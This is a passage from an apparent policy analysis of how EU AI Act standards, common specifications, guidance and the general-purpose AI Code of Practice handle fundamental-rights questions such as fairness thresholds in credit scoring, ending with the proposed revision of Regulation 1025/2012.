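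She proposes workshops between engineers and rights specialists, plain guidelines for the industry on EU rights, and regular reviews of drafts by experts in law, sociology and ethics. JTC 21 could also write a separate standard on assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights. The Dutch government already has a method for assessing algorithms in this way. For standards that affect rights, she would require representatives of the EU's lawmakers, particularly members of the European Parliament, to take part in drafting.

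Specialists in fundamental rights would improve the drafts. An engineer may think that removing ethnicity from loan data prevents discrimination, while a discrimination lawyer would ask whether applicants' postcodes reveal it anyway. In its draft request, the Commission had already told CEN and CENELEC to gather this expertise. But knowing discrimination law doesn't give someone the authority to choose between a threshold of 80% and one of 90%, and two equally qualified lawyers may choose differently. Adding a few members of Parliament to a working group would not solve this either, because they could not speak for the whole Parliament and their presence might make a weak compromise look democratic.

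Ho-Dac thinks the law, not standards, should set the acceptable level of infringement, and gives the Act's division of AI systems into risk categories as an example. The principle is right, but the categories don't set that level. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk without indicating how unequal its results may be. If the law doesn't set a level and standards must not, the decision is left to the provider.

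When the Ombudsman asked about the standards' effect on fundamental rights, the European Commission pointed to its own assessments, formal objections and the public enquiry. These checks could stop a standard that clearly conflicts with the law. They are less useful against a draft that sets no threshold for reviewers to compare with the law.

### Would disclosure be enough?

*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) suggests that standards should leave these questions to people with legitimate authority, who can decide them locally. It proposes standards that require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting to support those decisions. If standards bodies answered the questions themselves, the answers would lack democratic legitimacy. If they only wrote down what people already agreed on, as one major standards body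 has usually done, the standard would create a false sense of safety and leave developers to decide the rest.

For the loan software, such a standard would require the provider to publish approval, error and default rates for each group. A bank could compare products before buying one, and a supervisor could ask the bank why it chose a product with less equal results. If the clause fixed the measures and the sample, it would do well on arbitrary choice and verification, since an outsider could repeat the calculation. The national members would also find it easier to agree on than a limit on inequality, because no country would have to accept another's view of fairness.

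Disclosure helps only people who can act on it. The bank can choose the software, but may prefer the product that makes the most money. The applicant has more at stake and no say in the purchase. To detect bias, providers also need to know which group each person belongs to, and many companies don't collect data on ethnicity or disability. The Act allows providers to process such data for this purpose, but only under strict conditions.

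Disclosure would therefore work best together with a legal minimum. Lawmakers or a public authority would decide which inequalities require justification, the standard would specify how to measure them, and the provider would publish the results. The consumer organisation ANEC similarly wants standardisation to remain a technical tool that follows political decisions, and it calls for clearer requests from the Commission to make this possible.

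### One general standard or many specific ones?

The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few general requirements and would allow sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain, but point out that the first standardisation request was more open to specific rules, since it said that standards should cover particular domains and uses where relevant.

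In the layered scheme that Bisconti and Galisai propose, the general standard would contain "hooks" where a sector's profile inserts its targets. A profile for hospital triage software could set the minimum share of urgent cases the software must detect and require its confidence estimates to be reliable for every specified demographic group. A railway profile could use the same tests with different limits.

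This is a better design than one threshold for everything, but Bisconti and Galisai recognise a practical risk. An authority responsible for hospitals and one responsible for digital technology may each assume the other is checking a particular safeguard.

A sector committee can set a more relevant threshold than a general committee can, but it has no more authority to choose one. A committee on credit scoring would attract people from banks and credit agencies, who understand default rates well but whose employers would have to pay to meet a strict bias threshold. General committees at least include companies from other industries with less at stake. The case for leaving technical detail to sector committees is therefore much stronger than the case for letting them decide what is fair.

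In medical software and banking, the specialised supervisors that already exist could propose the limits instead.

### Common specifications under Article 41

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline, did not follow the request or delivered a text that does not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if no standard has been cited for the requirement and it does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

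The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, whose members include companies, civil society and academics. A committee of member states then votes on the text. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to ignore, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites an overlapping harmonised standard, it repeals the specification where the two overlap.

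According to Ho-Dac, during the negotiations some members of the European Parliament wanted the Commission to issue common specifications on fundamental rights, which would lapse once standards covered those rights. The final Act kept standards as the normal route but allows them to be replaced if they fail to address fundamental rights.

The standards bodies missed the August 2025 deadline, so that condition is already met for most of the ten areas. Whether a standard is likely "within a reasonable period" is more debatable. It is hardest to argue that one is likely for robustness, because JTC 21 began its separate project on robustness only in August 2026.

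EU law on diagnostic tests shows that common specifications can leave little room for arbitrary choice. In 2002 the Commission adopted technical specifications for the riskiest tests, including those that screen donated blood for HIV and hepatitis, and it adopted new ones under the current law in 2022. A manufacturer must try an HIV screening test on at least 5,000 blood donors, and at least 99.5% of the uninfected donors must test negative.

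Setting the number is still a value judgement, since a false alarm frightens a donor and wastes blood, but here a public authority made it with the agreement of member states. The subject was also much easier than fairness in lending, because laboratories can establish whether a donor has HIV and years of testing had shown what a good product could do. The specification covers only a narrow group of tests for one infection. If the Commission tried to write a single specification for every high-risk AI system, it would face the same difficulty as JTC 21.

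In February 2026, the Commission was not planning common specifications for the AI Act, but said it would reconsider if finished standards failed its assessment. Its position does not appear to have changed since. Its caution is understandable, because preparing its own rules could discourage experts from finishing the standards. But if it waits for finished standards to fail, it would start writing the replacement when companies most urgently need it.

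EU institutions have meanwhile been working on wider use of common specifications in other laws. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) concerns a proposal to amend several product laws for this purpose, including those on machinery, batteries and protective equipment. For gas appliances, a European Parliament summary describes common specifications as a last resort for an urgent concern, available only until the revised standardisation law enters into force. The Parliament could send the Commission a detailed explanation of any faults in a specification, but the Commission would decide whether to change it.

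Kommerskollegium warns that adopting common specifications before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. It also wants the EU to resolve the copyright question, so that the specifications are accessible and compatible with international standards. Common specifications would also not satisfy critics who think the Act itself is the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time.

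### Guidance and the Code of Practice

The Commission could also fill the gaps left by late standards with guidance, which it can write faster than a specification because member states don't have to vote on it. The guidance could explain, for example, when a difference between groups needs a justification, and include worked cases from hiring and lending. A court could reject the Commission's reading of the law, but the guidance would still help providers that have no standard to follow and authorities that have to judge those providers' choices.

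The EU tried another method for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of a Code of Practice, and nearly 1,000 people took part, including academics, civil society groups and companies. The drafting took about nine months, from September 2024 to 10 July 2025, while EN 18286 took nearly 41 months from the first request to its citation. The public could read successive drafts of the Code for free, a clear advantage over JTC 21's confidential drafts.

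The independent chairs wrote the Code, so a company could not win an argument just by having many employees take part. Companies still had influence, because model providers had their own workshops with the chairs and the Code was useful only if they signed it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires providers of the most advanced models to assess four named risks: harmful manipulation, large cyberattacks, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each provider defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and justifies the decision. Providers must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four named risks. The Code is more specific than EN 18286 about which dangers to examine, but it lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable,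 as prEN 18228 does.

| Instrument | Who writes it | How specific it has been | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Experts from national standards bodies | Exact for light curtains, procedural for AI quality management | Presumption of conformity once cited |
| Common specification | The Commission, with a vote by member states | Sample sizes and pass marks for HIV tests | Presumption of conformity, and providers must justify departures |
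| Guidance | The Commission | Usually explanations and examples | No presumption of conformity |
| Code of Practice | Independent chairs, with public comments | Named risks and procedures, but providers set acceptable levels | Signatories can rely on it to show compliance, but without the presumption |

The comparison suggests that a narrow subject and agreed measurements do more to make a rule specific than changing who writes it. Public authorship still matters, because people affected by a common specification can hold the Commission and their governments responsible for the number in it.

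### The revision of Regulation 1025/2012

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation to replace the one from 2012. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. It would also let other standards organisations contribute and let companies use interim documents to support their claims of conformity. The expected savings are €300 million a year, according to *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini, 2026).

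Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an article for the open-source policy group OpenForum Europe. The proposal also includes a Chief Standardisation Officer, a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation, and new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. The transparency requirements could address some of the complaints about JTC 21, depending on whether they cover experts' employers and working documents.

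Opening the system to other organisations would give the Commission an alternative if CEN and CENELEC were late. Software engineers already write many of their standards outside the official bodies, often faster. But companies dominate many of those groups too, so opening the system would do little for the people whose rights are at stake. Interim documents have a similar drawback if providers can rely on them before the public has had a chance to comment.

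ANEC had asked for focused amendments instead of an overhaul, and warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness. It also wanted to replace the outside consultants with a permanent assessment body within the Commission, made up of experts from several disciplines. Such a body could include discrimination lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers, so it would be better suited to judging an AI standard than a reviewer who checks only the clauses and tests.

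The Commission had planned to present the revision of the standardisation regulation together with changes to the New Legislative Framework and to market surveillance, according to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. Lawmakers could use the framework to require each product law to separate political choices from technical ones. A new standardisation regulation can change who writes a standard and how quickly, but the AI Act would still set no limit on unequal treatment for drafters to apply.

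The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal. They took more than three years to pass the AI Act, but only about eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus. Even at the faster pace, the new regulation would not become law before mid-2027, about six months before the AI Act's requirements for hiring and credit software apply.
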